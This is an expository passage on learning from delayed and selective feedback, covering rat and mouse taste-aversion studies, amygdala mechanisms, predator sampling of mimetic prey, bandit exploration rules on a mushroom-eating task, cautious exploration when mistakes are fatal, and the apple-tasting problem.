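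In 1966, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling tested how long the gap between drinking and illness could be. They gave rats sweet water and later injected them with a drug that causes nausea. Garcia (1981) reports in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that delays of up to 30 minutes barely weakened the aversion. Rats also learned from benefits. Rats short of thiamine, a vitamin, drank more sweet water after they had received thiamine following an earlier drink of it, and a delay of 30 minutes again made little difference.

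Smith and Roll (1967), in *Trace conditioning with X-rays as an aversive stimulus*, extended the delay between drinking and irradiation to half a day. Spector (2019), in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*, describes the procedure. Rats learned to drink their water in a daily 20-minute session. One day they were given saccharin solution, which they had never tasted, instead of water. Different groups received X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later. Starting a day after the X-rays, the rats could choose between saccharin and water for two days. Even the 12-hour group drank somewhat less saccharin than rats that had received no radiation, although the statistical evidence for this difference was marginal. With sugar solution, the longest effective delay was about six hours.

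The delay between the drink and the illness was probably even longer. In *Time course of radiation-induced taste aversion conditioning*, Carroll and Smith gave rats a similar dose of gamma radiation, and the rats began to drink less only about 90 minutes later.

Learning theorists of the time expected an animal to learn from an outcome only if it followed almost immediately. In many other kinds of experiment, animals learn nothing if the delay is longer than a few seconds. An eligibility trace that faded that fast would be gone long before the illness, and a much slower one would also link the illness to everything else the rat did before it fell ill. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite several studies in which rats learned without any aftertaste, which answers the possible objection that the delay is not real because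 the taste stays in the mouth or returns from the stomach.

### Blaming flavours and ignoring sights and sounds

A slowly fading memory of a meal can help a rat learn what made it ill if the rat considers only a few possible causes. Garcia and Koelling (1966) showed that rats do narrow the causes in this way in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Thirsty rats licked a spout, and each lick brought either a sweet taste or a flash of light with a click. The researchers then punished drinking with a shock to the feet or with X-rays that made the rats ill. Rats that were shocked avoided only the bright, noisy water, while rats that became ill avoided only the sweet water. Garcia and his colleagues later found the same pattern with the size and taste of food pellets.

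The taste had no effect on the rats that received shocks, so rats do not simply notice tastes more than lights. But illness might make rats wary of anything sweet, even if they had not tasted it beforehand. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* acknowledges that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later studies added. In one such study, which Garcia describes, illness alone made rats less keen on a new sweet taste. This effect was present after 35 minutes and gone after six hours, whereas rats that had tasted something before their illness still avoided it a month later.

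Kalat and Rozin discuss the psychologist Samuel Revusky's theory of how this restriction helps animals learn despite long delays. In this theory, an animal always blames the most recent thing that could be responsible. For a shock, that could be any of the many sights and sounds of the past minute, but for illness it can only be a taste, and a rat may taste nothing new for hours. This cannot be the whole explanation, because aversions weaken with delay even if the rat tastes nothing in between. Three strong new flavours during the delay also interfered less than the theory would predict.

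An animal that could recognise poison only by its flavour would have to taste it each time. Garcia describes an experiment in which hawks ate a black mouse, received a toxic injection, and then refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted different, the hawks backed away from the next black mouse on sight but eagerly accepted white ones. Taste also helps rats learn to avoid a smell. Rats did not develop an aversion to a smell alone when illness followed after 30 minutes, but if they had smelled and tasted the drink together, they later avoided the smell even when illness had come two hours after drinking.

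### Blaming new foods before familiar ones

If a rat drinks something new and something familiar before it falls ill, it mainly avoids the new drink afterwards, even if it drank the familiar one second. With this rule, the forager that blamed safe blue berries for its illness would have blamed the poisonous red one instead, if it already knew blue berries and had never eaten red ones.

Very little experience is enough to make a food familiar. Kalat and Rozin gave some rats a protein solution for 20 minutes. On a later day, all the rats drank it briefly and, half an hour after the drink appeared, received lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Rats that had tasted the solution once before developed a weaker aversion to it than rats that had not. One taste three weeks earlier weakened the aversion about as much as one taste the day before.

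Rats can remember a flavour for three weeks, so they have hardly forgotten it after six hours. Kalat and Rozin therefore proposed that aversions are weaker when illness comes longer after eating because the rat gradually learns that the food is safe. This would be reasonable, since the longer a rat feels well after eating, the less likely it is that the food was poisonous. Suppose half of all new foods are poisonous, and that half of all poisonings cause symptoms within two hours and three quarters within four. The chance that a food is poisonous then falls from 50% to 33% after two hours without symptoms, and to 20% after four.

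In a test of this idea, some rats drank the same new drink twice, four hours and half an hour before they were poisoned. Other rats drank it only once, half an hour before. The rats that drank twice learned a weaker aversion. The same happened in three further versions of the experiment, one of which used salt water and shorter delays. If a fading trace explained the effect of delay, the second drink should have restored the trace, and the rats that drank twice should have learned at least as strong an aversion as the others.

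A simple fading trace does not easily explain the result, although the flavour may just have become less surprising without the rats concluding anything about safety. Another experiment, in which rats under anaesthetic during the delay could learn over longer delays than usual, fits the theory well. A trace that faded passively should have faded in them too.

### Between the meal and the illness

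In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) used animals' tendency to blame new foods for illness to study how the brain connects a flavour with a later illness. They gave sweetened grape Kool-Aid to mice that had never tasted it and to mice that had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes later, they injected the mice with lithium chloride. Two days later, the mice could choose between Kool-Aid and water. The mice that were new to the flavour before the injection strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

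Both groups had tasted the same liquid and suffered the same illness, so differences between their brains reflected how familiar the flavour was. The researchers stained the brains for Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. They examined separate sets of mice after the drink, during the illness and at the final test. At all three stages, a network in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, was more active in mice that had found the flavour new. The difference was clearest in the central amygdala.

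The central amygdala also receives illness signals from hindbrain cells called CGRP neurons. When Zimmerman and colleagues switched these neurons on with light 30 minutes after the drink, the mice developed an aversion without lithium chloride, but again only if the flavour was new.

Since Fos staining shows each brain at only one moment, it could not reveal whether the same cells responded to the flavour and to the illness. The researchers therefore implanted fine probes in the central amygdala and recorded individual neurons throughout the experiment. They compared three hypotheses:

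| Hypothesis | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|
| Flavour cells keep firing until the illness begins. | Almost all of them became quieter once the mouse stopped drinking. |
| The illness signal makes the flavour cells fire again. | It strongly activated flavour cells and had little effect on other cells. |
| The illness signal activates different cells, which later become part of the flavour memory. | Cells that had not responded to the flavour showed no sign of joining the memory. |

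About 34% of the recorded cells responded to the new flavour, compared with 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water. The mice spent the delay in a different box, so their surroundings could not have reminded them of the drink. The cells that responded to the new flavour fired with each burst of light to the CGRP neurons, and fired again when lithium chloride made the mice ill. In mice without CGRP neurons, illness no longer preferentially activated these cells, and the mice learned less.

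Two days later, the flavour cells that had reacted most to the illness signal responded more strongly to the flavour than they had at first. When mice got used to a flavour without becoming ill, these responses weakened. This resembles Kalat and Rozin's learned safety, although the recordings compared different days, not the first few hours after a drink.

Zimmerman and colleagues controlled the illness signal, but they did not silence the flavour cells alone while the mice were ill. We therefore know that CGRP neurons cause both the renewed firing and the aversion, but the evidence that the firing leads to the aversion is only correlational. In these recordings, the mice also chose only between one new flavour and plain water. Learning which food to avoid is harder for a mouse that has eaten two new ones, and the researchers leave open how precisely the illness signal could pick out one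 of them.

Something must also mark the flavour cells during the 30 minutes when they are quiet. New flavours increased the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while familiar flavours hardly did. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the enzyme acts as a chemical eligibility trace by starting slower changes that leave the cells easier to excite. Carter (2025), in an independent commentary, points out that nobody has yet tested whether blocking the enzyme prevents the renewed firing, or whether the cells stay excitable over the longest delay between flavour and illness at which mice can still learn.

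In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) propose a different trace. They studied neurons that release acetylcholine, a chemical that can change, for long periods, how easily other cells fire. These neurons overlap with the group that carries the illness signal, and they release acetylcholine into the central amygdala both when an animal drinks something new and when it later feels ill. In slices of brain tissue, acetylcholine made central amygdala cells respond more strongly to glutamate, the transmitter CGRP neurons use to excite them, and the effect lasted long enough to be relevant to this kind of learning. Reducing the acetylcholine signal weakened the learning and blocked important changes in the amygdala that normally accompany it.

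The two accounts are mostly compatible. Zimmerman and colleagues explain which cells the illness signal activates, and Fleming and colleagues offer a reason why those cells might still be responsive when the signal arrives. Acetylcholine and protein kinase A could be parts of the same process. But acetylcholine activated cells widely in the tissue slices, so it does not by itself explain why illness specifically activates the cells for one recent flavour. Acetylcholine might strengthen only the cells that were active when the animal drank. An experimenter could block acetylcholine during the drink in some animals and during the illness in others, then check whether the flavour cells fire again.

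### How many unfamiliar prey a predator should try

A predator that correctly identifies which meal made it ill may still not know whether to eat similar prey again. Many toxic animals have bright warning colours, and some harmless species, called Batesian mimics, have evolved to look like them. A bird that eats one of these prey learns whether that individual was toxic, but gets only imperfect evidence about whether the next one will be.

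In 2011, the biologist Thomas Sherratt published a model of how many such prey a predator should try, which Teichmann, Broom and Alonso (2014) summarise in *The Application of Temporal Difference Learning in Optimal Diet Models*. In the model, the predator does not know what share of the prey is toxic. It assigns probabilities to a range of possible shares, updates them by Bayes' rule after each attack, and takes into account how much it could learn from each attack for later encounters.

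Suppose a harmless prey is worth +2, a toxic one is worth −3, and leaving a prey alone is worth nothing. Attacking then pays on average if fewer than 40% of the prey are toxic. If the predator at first considers every share equally likely, then after n attacks, k of them on toxic prey, it expects the next prey to be toxic with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Before the first attack, the probability that the prey is toxic is 1/2, so attacking loses 0.5 on average. The probability falls to 1/3 if the first prey is harmless, which makes further attacks worthwhile, and rises to 2/3 if it is toxic.

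We can find the best plan by working backwards from the last prey the predator will meet. If it will meet only three, it should leave them all alone, because even the best plan that starts with an attack loses 0.08 on average. If it will meet four, it should attack the first and stop if that one is toxic. This plan gains 0.17 on average. A predator that expects to meet more prey can accept larger losses while learning.

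A predator that follows the best plan can still stop attacking too soon. If only a quarter of the prey are toxic, each is worth +0.75 on average. But one predator in four finds that its first prey is toxic, and if it expects to meet only four prey, it then refuses the rest, which protects both the harmless and the toxic ones. If it expected to meet many more, it would sometimes keep attacking after a toxic first prey, but a longer run of toxic prey could still stop it.

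In Müllerian mimicry, several toxic species share a warning pattern, so predators that sample one species also learn about the others. Aubier and Sherratt (2015), in *Diversity in Müllerian mimicry*, use the optimal sampling strategy to explain why warning patterns still vary within and between regions.

### How harmless prey profit from toxic ones

Sherratt's model assumes that the costs and benefits of attacking stay the same. Teichmann and colleagues wanted a model for changing environments, so they used temporal-difference learning. Their predator chooses between brightly coloured prey and other food that always pays 1. A mimic pays 2 and a toxic prey pays 1 − t², where t is its toxicity. If a share p of the coloured prey are mimics, the average payoff from attacking is

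R = 2p + (1 − t²)(1 − p).

Attacking is better than eating the other food if t is below √(p/(1 − p)). This limit is 1 when there are equal numbers of mimics and toxic prey, and 2 when there are four mimics for every toxic prey.

However, the predator does not always choose the better option. It uses a rule called softmax, which makes better options more likely but never rules out the worse one. Here the rule gives an attack probability of

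1/(1 + e^(1 − R)).

For toxic prey with t = 2, which pay −3, this gives the following results:

| Share of mimics | Average payoff from attacking | Chance that the predator attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.0 | 5% |
| 50% | −0.5 | 18% |
| 80% | +1.0 | 50% |
| 100% | +2.0 | 73% |

Harmless prey that predators could recognise as harmless would face the 73% risk in the last row. Looking toxic reduces this risk to 5% when mimics are rare. As mimics become more common, the disguise protects them less, and predators also attack the toxic species more often. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes another simulation, in which mimics are more likely to benefit without harming the toxic species when the predator chooses its diet optimally.

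Unlike the unlucky predators in Sherratt's model, this one attacks too often. When half the prey are mimics and t = 2, it earns 0.73 on average, although it could earn 1 by always eating the other food. At t = 3, attacks are so harmful that it almost stops making them, and it earns 0.93. The predator therefore does worst when prey are moderately toxic. Teichmann and colleagues argue that exploration requires some attacks on bad prey, and that these attacks are useful if the prey may change.

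But their calculation covers only a predator that already knows the correct average payoffs, so the predator learns nothing from its extra attacks. These attacks result from the softmax rule, and their number depends on the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times larger, a predator facing equal numbers of mimics and toxic prey with t = 2 would almost never attack. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how many attacks on toxic prey are useful exploration.

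A predator can also taste its prey and spit out the toxic ones. In one version of the model, this predator rejects 86% of toxic prey when t = 2. Tasting raises the average payoff from attacking a half-mimic population from −0.5 to almost +1.4, so the predator attacks more often than not. It gets information about the prey without suffering the full harm of eating it, and the mimics lose much of their protection. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* reports experimental evidence that birds reject prey by taste, depending on how reliable the prey's warning colours are.

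Barnett (2012) cites laboratory studies in which predators that had learned the warning signals still ate toxic prey, depending on how much they needed the nutrients and how much toxin they had already consumed. A hungry bird may get more benefit than harm from a mildly toxic insect. A bird that eats prey with warning colours is therefore not necessarily making a mistake or testing its beliefs.

Selective feedback may also protect imperfect mimics. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* simulates a predator that has to distinguish ants from harmless animals that move like them. The predator changes its criteria only after it attacks, so it may keep ignoring mimics that move only roughly like ants.

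### Lasting aversions to harmless food

The rules that help animals identify which food made them ill also lead them to blame harmless food. The psychologist Martin Seligman became ill the night after a dinner of filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. *Classical Conditioning* recounts that the cause was probably flu, but even after learning this, he could not bear the taste or sight of the sauce.

Garcia's observations of rats suggest why learning about the flu made no difference. When a flavour comes before a shock, rats treat it as a warning. When it comes before illness, they gape, retch and rub their chins on the floor, as if the flavour had become disgusting. A person who only predicted that béarnaise sauce would cause nausea could abandon that prediction after learning about the flu, but disgust does not depend on the prediction. The disgust also stops the person from eating the sauce again,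 even though doing so might correct the aversion.

How often these aversions are mistaken depends on how dangerous new foods are. Suppose 5% of new foods are poisonous and always cause illness, and an animal has a 1% chance of falling ill for some other reason after any meal. If it falls ill after eating a new food, the food is the cause about 84% of the time. If only 0.5% of new foods are poisonous, which may be closer to the rate for someone eating in restaurants, the food is the cause only about a third of the time. Avoiding any new food that is followed by illness serves a wild rat well, but at this lower rate it would produce about two false aversions for every correct one.

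An animal that blames a flavour for its illness can also be misled when the food really was poisoned. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early experiments in which Rzóska mixed poison into rats' food. Rats that survived refused the same mixture afterwards but readily ate the same poison in a different food. They had learned to avoid a harmless ingredient instead of the poison. Wild rats often survive new baits because they eat very little of an unfamiliar food at first, usually too little to kill them.

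The tendency to trust familiar foods causes the opposite mistake. The mice that were familiar with Kool-Aid kept drinking it after an illness that, as far as they could tell, it had caused. If a familiar food becomes poisonous, an animal that survives will probably eat it again and get more evidence. Familiarity also gives a food only limited protection from aversion. Garcia notes that rats, coyotes, hawks and children have all developed aversions to familiar foods, and that animals with a chronic illness often come to prefer new ones.

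None of these mechanisms helps if the harm never reaches the animal that made the choice. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of frogs that lay their eggs in a pond and leave. If a warmer climate dries the pond early and the tadpoles die, the mother never finds out, so she has no reason to choose a deeper pond next time. Gannets that follow fishing boats get misleading feedback, because the discarded fish are an easy meal for the adults but poor food for their chicks.

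## When tasting an uncertain item is worth the risk

An animal that refuses every food it has ever blamed for an illness avoids some poison but also misses some good food. Whether it should taste such a food again depends on how likely the food is to be safe and how often the animal will come across it.

Suppose a safe item pays 5, a poisonous one costs 35, and refusing either pays nothing. One taste settles which it is. An agent thinks the item is safe with probability q and expects to meet it N times, including now. If the item is safe, the agent can eat it every time and gain 5N. If it is poisonous, the agent loses 35 once and refuses it from then on. Tasting therefore gains

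5Nq − 35(1 − q)

on average, which is positive when N is greater than 7(1 − q)/q. An agent that gives the item an even chance of being safe should taste it if more than 7 encounters remain. If it puts the chance at only 10%, it needs more than 63.

An agent that counted only the payoff of the current meal would refuse any food less than 87.5% likely to be safe. Testing a food is also valuable because, if the food is good, the agent can eat it again later. A food the agent will rarely encounter may not be worth testing even if it is good, so some false negatives are sensible.

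Delay makes testing less attractive. If the agent refuses the item for d encounters while it waits to see whether it falls ill, it misses d meals if the item is safe, so testing is worthwhile only if N exceeds d + 7(1 − q)/q.

### When one good meal proves little

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) turns a set of records on edible and poisonous mushrooms into a task with noisy outcomes. Eating an edible mushroom always gives a reward of +5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 half the time and +5 otherwise, an average of −15. Refusing gives 0. A reward of −35 proves that a mushroom is poisonous, but either kind can give +5.

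Suppose the agent meets one kind of mushroom repeatedly and starts with q = 0.5. Edible mushrooms give good meals twice as often as poisonous ones, so each good meal doubles the odds that the kind is edible.

| Good meals so far | Belief that the kind is edible | Average payoff of the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −5.0 |
| 1 | 67% | −1.7 |
| 2 | 80% | +1.0 |
| 3 | 89% | +2.8 |

After one good meal, the next one still has a negative average payoff, so an agent that took a single test meal and then judged each further meal by its immediate payoff would stop, even though the test went well. A better plan is to keep eating until the first loss of 35. With a poisonous kind, this plan takes two meals and loses 30 in total, on average. At q = 0.5, it is worth starting if at least six encounters remain. This is slightly fewer than in the noiseless case, because a poisonous meal sometimes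 does no harm.

This noise can only make a poisonous mushroom look edible, so it cannot cause the mistake of the forager that gave up brown mushrooms after one rotten specimen. Where good items also cause occasional losses, a loss does not prove that an item is bad, and an agent may need to keep testing after one.

### How exploration rules return to a refused item

Few agents can calculate the best plan for a realistic problem, so programmers use simpler rules. The simplest is random exploration, the ε-greedy rule described earlier. With ε = 5%, an agent eats one in forty of the mushrooms it would otherwise refuse, since half of its random choices are refusals. If it starts at q = 0.5 with an edible kind of mushroom, it needs two good meals before eating looks worthwhile, which takes 80 encounters on average. In that time it misses 78 meals, worth 390 in total. With a poisonous kind, it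 loses an average of 0.375 per encounter for as long as it keeps exploring, because it tests mushrooms it knows to be poisonous as often as ones it knows nothing about.

An agent with optimistic starting values assumes at first that every kind is good. Suppose its estimate for each kind starts at +5 and moves by a tenth of each prediction error. One loss of 35 lowers the estimate to 1, so the agent keeps eating, and a second loss in a row lowers it to −2.6. The agent therefore suffers at least two severe losses from each poisonous kind before it stops eating it, but it also doesn't reject a good kind after one unlucky meal. Optimism only delays refusal, because once the estimate is below zero, nothing in this rule makes the agent try that kind again. Blundell and colleagues note that a neural network can be optimistic in this way by accident, depending on its initial settings.

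An upper confidence bound gives the agent a reason to return. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the average payoff so far, and a common form of the score is

average + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the number of encounters, n is the number of meals and c sets the size of the bonus. The agent eats when the score is above zero. While it refuses, the average and n stay the same but t grows, so the score eventually rises above zero again. For a poisonous kind that pays −15 on average, this happens often enough to keep n near (c/15)² ln t. With c = 30, the agent has eaten about 18 poisonous meals after 100 encounters and about 37 after 10,000. The tests become much rarer but never stop, even though a single loss of 35 should have settled the matter. The rule fails to notice this because it uses only the average and the number of meals.

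Some versions of the bonus leave out the growing term. LinUCB, one of the exploration methods compared in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025), uses a bonus that is a fixed multiple of the uncertainty in the prediction. Refusing a mushroom doesn't change that uncertainty, so if refusal always gives a known reward of zero, an agent using such a bonus may never return to a kind of mushroom it has given up.

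In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible state of the world at random before each decision, in proportion to how probable it considers each, and does what would be best in that state. With q = 0.1, it has a one in ten chance of eating the item at each encounter. Refusing does not change q, so the agent first eats the item after ten encounters on average. If it then loses 35, q falls to zero and it never eats that kind again.

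*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) points out that Thompson sampling does not take into account how many encounters remain. Suppose one taste is conclusive, q is 0.1 and the agent will meet the item 20 times. The agent should not taste it, because a test is worthwhile only if there are more than 63 encounters. Thompson sampling nevertheless has an 88% chance of tasting the item if it is poisonous, and loses about 22 on average. The rule also depends on accurate beliefs. An agent that is wrongly certain that an item is poisonous will never draw a world in which the item is safe, so it will never taste it.

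When outcomes are delayed, an agent using an upper confidence bound can keep eating a poisonous item because no result arrives to lower the item's score. If the poison takes ten encounters to act, the agent can eat the item at all ten, whereas an agent using Thompson sampling would eat it about once at q = 0.1.

### How people choose what to test

People seem to judge exploration by its usual result rather than its average. Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, gave 20 students a board of 144 unmarked keys. Only the first press of a key could win or lose money, and pressing it again paid nothing. In one game, a new key lost 1 shekel nine times in ten and won 10 otherwise, so trying new keys paid 0.1 on average. The second game reversed the gains and losses, so trying new keys lost 0.1 on average. By the last 20 of 100 choices, the students tried new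 keys 31% of the time in the first game and 69% in the second. People with this tendency would taste new foods too often where poison is rare but severe, and too rarely where most new foods are slightly unpleasant and a few are excellent.

People sometimes avoid the option they know least about, whereas an upper confidence bound would favour it. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people turned over cards at different tables to learn about the decks. They usually chose the table they were less certain about. But on about a fifth of the trials, when they knew very little about either table, they preferred the more familiar one. They gained and lost nothing while exploring, so fear of a bad outcome cannot explain this. The paper suggests that they were saving mental effort.

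### Results on the mushroom task

Blundell and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with random exploration in agents that used neural networks to predict payoffs from a mushroom's features. In their Thompson sampling agent, called Bayes by Backprop, each network connection has a range of plausible strengths, and the agent draws a strength from each range before deciding. It ate some mushrooms from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. An agent that picked at random 5% of the time seemed to explore too much.

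An agent that never explored on purpose ate nothing for about the first 1,000 mushrooms, then suddenly began to eat and did much better. Blundell and colleagues suggest that training on refusals had also changed the network's predictions about eating, because the network uses the same connections to predict the outcomes of both. The forager with a separate estimate for each kind could not recover this way. Even in a neural network, training on refusals can't be relied on to shift the predictions about eating in a particular direction.

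Riquelme and colleagues later tested many more methods, with 50 runs on each problem. They measured regret, which is how much less a learner earns than the best fixed rule would have earned. As a share of the regret from choosing at random, the mushroom results included:

| Method | Standard settings | Settings tuned on the mushroom task |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with a linear model | 2.4% | 1.8% |
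| Bayes by Backprop | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| Neural network with random exploration | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Neural network that always does what looks best | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Despite this good result, Bayes by Backprop usually ranked in the bottom half on other problems. Riquelme and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training. The method needs many training steps to estimate its uncertainty well, but an agent that has to act after every few observations uses these estimates before they are ready. They also found that the randomness of ordinary training often provided enough exploration by itself.

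Recent regret figures are much lower, but most come from an easier task. *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (Gupta, Tavker and colleagues, 2026) reports regret of about 38 on the mushroom data for models already trained to predict from small tables of examples, compared with 252 for a neural network using Thompson sampling. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 over 10,000 mushrooms for a similar model, compared with 494 for Thompson sampling with a linear model. In both papers, the agent earns 1 for naming a mushroom's type correctly and 0 otherwise, so if it answers "poisonous" and earns 0, it knows the mushroom was edible.

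*AIBL* (2026) and *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) also use the choice between eating and refusing, but they reward correct refusals as well. The first studies a system that learns from stored examples, and the second uses a language model to guess outcomes.

| Version | Eat edible | Eat poisonous | Refuse edible | Refuse poisonous | Does refusing reveal the type? |
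|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blundell and colleagues | +5 | −35 or +5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gupta and colleagues; Tan and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| *AIBL* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations* | +5 | −35 | 0 | +5 | Yes |

Only the original version has selective feedback. In the others, an agent that wrongly refuses an edible mushroom sees its mistake at once. This may be why, in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, always doing what looked best gave a regret of 36, as low as that of any exploration method. They attribute the result to the simplicity of the problem, which may also be a reason. Anand and Liaw report a lower regret for random exploration (154) than for an upper confidence bound (214) or one form of Thompson sampling (351). But they describe the mushroom payoffs in two incompatible ways, so the ranking is hard to interpret.

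The wheel bandit is a better test of whether a learner gets stuck on a safe choice, and Riquelme and colleagues designed it for this purpose. The learner sees a random point in a circle and chooses among five actions. The first always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four usually give about 1, but if the point is near the edge, one of them gives about 50, and which one depends on the quarter of the circle the point is in. A learner that settles on the first action never finds the large rewards. Riquelme and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the learner's experience and used one at random to choose each action. The learner still got stuck, possibly because none of the networks had been trained on enough large rewards to make its predictions differ from the others'.

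*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) addresses this weakness by mixing imagined outcomes into the training data. The imagined outcomes come from the agent's prior assumptions and lose weight as real ones accumulate. An agent that has never seen a large payoff can therefore still consider one possible. On exploration problems that included the wheel bandit, this method did at least as well as groups of networks, although it trains only one.

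Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of ordinary training, which was often enough on other problems, was not enough on the wheel. A learner may therefore need to explore deliberately to break a safe habit. But the wheel rewards persistence and barely penalizes recklessness, because a failed test loses only about 0.2 and a successful one gains nearly 49. A mushroom eater, by contrast, risks losing 35 to gain 5.

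### When a test can be fatal

The value of a test changes completely if the agent may not survive it. Suppose a poisonous item kills, and the agent would otherwise earn b from other food for each encounter that remains. Tasting a safe item gains 5N, as before, but tasting a poisonous one now loses bN. The agent should taste only if

q > b/(b + 5).

N drops out because a longer future increases the loss from dying and the gain from a new food by the same factor. The item must be more than 50% likely to be safe if other food is worth 5 per encounter, and more than 90% likely if other food is worth 45. An agent with good food and a long future therefore has no reason to test a doubtful item that might kill it.

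Random exploration is especially dangerous here. An agent that eats one in forty of the deadly mushrooms it meets has only an 8% chance of surviving a hundred encounters. Averages that include only survivors hide this danger, as they did for the simulated bean eaters that ran out of energy before they had learned.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all theory about learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Some of it limits the size of a loss, and some lets the agent restart or return to any earlier situation. Under either assumption, the agent can try everything and make up its losses later. Their own model makes neither assumption. Refusing gives a reward of zero and no information, while acting can gain at most 1 and lose any amount.

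Without further assumptions, an agent cannot learn safely. If one of two untried actions is enormously good and the other enormously bad, it can only guess. Liaw and Plaut therefore assume that acting pays off in one familiar situation and that similar situations have similar payoffs. Specifically, if two situations are a distance D apart, their payoffs differ by at most LD, where L is a fixed number.

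Caution is provably necessary under these assumptions. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. The loss can still be infinite if the agent first waits a fixed number of rounds or acts only with some fixed probability.

They also prove that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose L is 1 and the agent will face 100 situations, all at a distance of 100 from the familiar one. Acting might pay 1 every time, or it might pay −99. If the agent always refuses, it could miss 100. If it tries once to find out, it could lose 99. Neither policy keeps the possible loss small compared with the number of rounds. (The next section deals with unavoidable mistakes when a single error cannot be so costly.)

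One algorithm tests only situations within a certain distance of the familiar one. This limits the damage from any one test, since a payoff at distance D cannot be worse than −LD. The algorithm also stops acting wherever earlier results show that acting would be harmful. The agent can allow a larger distance if it expects more rounds. If situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round tends to zero.

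The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, and mushrooms in the standard records have 22. It also fails if a deadly species looks almost exactly like an edible one, because mushrooms that look similar can then have very different payoffs. An agent would have to measure similarity by features that separate the two species.

### Smaller tests and outside help

An agent can also make each test less dangerous by eating less. Suppose a tenth of a normal meal has a tenth of the effect but is just as informative. If the item has a 10% chance of being safe, eight encounters are then enough to justify a test, instead of 64. Wild rats similarly eat only a little of an unfamiliar food at first.

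A small dose helps only if the agent can detect a poison from it without serious harm. If a small dose causes symptoms for only one poisonous item in five, feeling well afterwards raises a 50% chance that the item is safe to just 56%. The agent must also wait long enough for symptoms before taking more, because several small doses of a slow poison in quick succession can add up to a dangerous dose.

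The usual exploration rules would not lead an agent to try small doses. A full meal is better if the item is safe, and refusing is better if it is poisonous, so a small dose is never the best action in any world that Thompson sampling might draw. Riquelme and colleagues note that neither Thompson sampling nor upper confidence bounds chooses actions whose only value is the information they provide. A designer who wants an agent to take small doses therefore has to build in a reason to take them.

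Another approach limits testing to what a surplus can cover. Liaw and Plaut describe a group of methods that assume the agent has a safe fallback that yields more than it needs, by a known margin. If the fallback yields 10 a day, the agent needs 8 a day on average, and the worst possible test result is −35, the agent can test on up to 4.4% of days and still meet its needs on average. If no limit on the loss is known, no testing rate above zero is sure to meet those needs. The average is also the wrong measure for an agent that would starve after one bad day.

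An informed source can make tasting unnecessary. Suppose an item has a 10% chance of being safe and the agent will meet it 20 times. Tasting is not worthwhile, but a reliable answer is worth up to 10, because one time in ten it would let the agent eat 20 meals worth 5 each. Even imperfect advice can make tasting worthwhile. If a guide who is right nine times in ten calls the item safe, the chance that it is safe rises from 10% to 50%, and 20 encounters are then more than enough to justify a taste.

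*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts (2025)* measured the benefit of such help in simulated problems with 50 possible actions. Agents that first learned from 2,000 samples of an expert's experience and then used Thompson sampling had almost no regret from the start. When agents could use past data to choose which source to learn from, they learned about 10% faster. The expert in these simulations was a real authority on the problem, but a false warning from a trusted source can stop people from ever finding out that an item is good, as the planted notes in the bean game showed.

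Researchers have also proved guarantees for agents that ask a mentor when a situation looks dangerous, even if some mistakes are irreversible. Liaw and Plaut object that a mentor may not be available, and that providing a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical. They designed their cautious algorithm for the time before help arrives.

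## How many mistakes are unavoidable when refused items stay unlabelled

If no single mistake does much harm, we can judge a learner by how many mistakes it makes. In a 2000 article on apple tasting, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long asked how many mistakes a learner must make if it never finds out whether the items it refuses were good.

### The apple-tasting game

In each of the game's T rounds, an adversary chooses an item to show the learner, who eats or refuses it. The learner finds out whether the item was good only by eating it. Eating a bad item and refusing a good one each count as one mistake. A limit on mistakes that holds against every adversary holds for every sequence of items.

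In the original story, which Grant and Leslie retell, a worker in a packing plant tastes apples to keep rotten ones off the market. Nobody can sell an apple with a bite in it, so tasting a good apple is a mistake. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) reverse this in *Apple Tasting*, where the mistake is tasting a rotten apple. The mathematics is the same, because it depends only on which action reveals whether the apple is rotten.

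| | Packing plant | Forager |
|---|---|---|
| **Action that reveals the truth** | Taste the apple | Eat the mushroom |
| **Action that reveals nothing** | Send the apple to market | Leave the mushroom |
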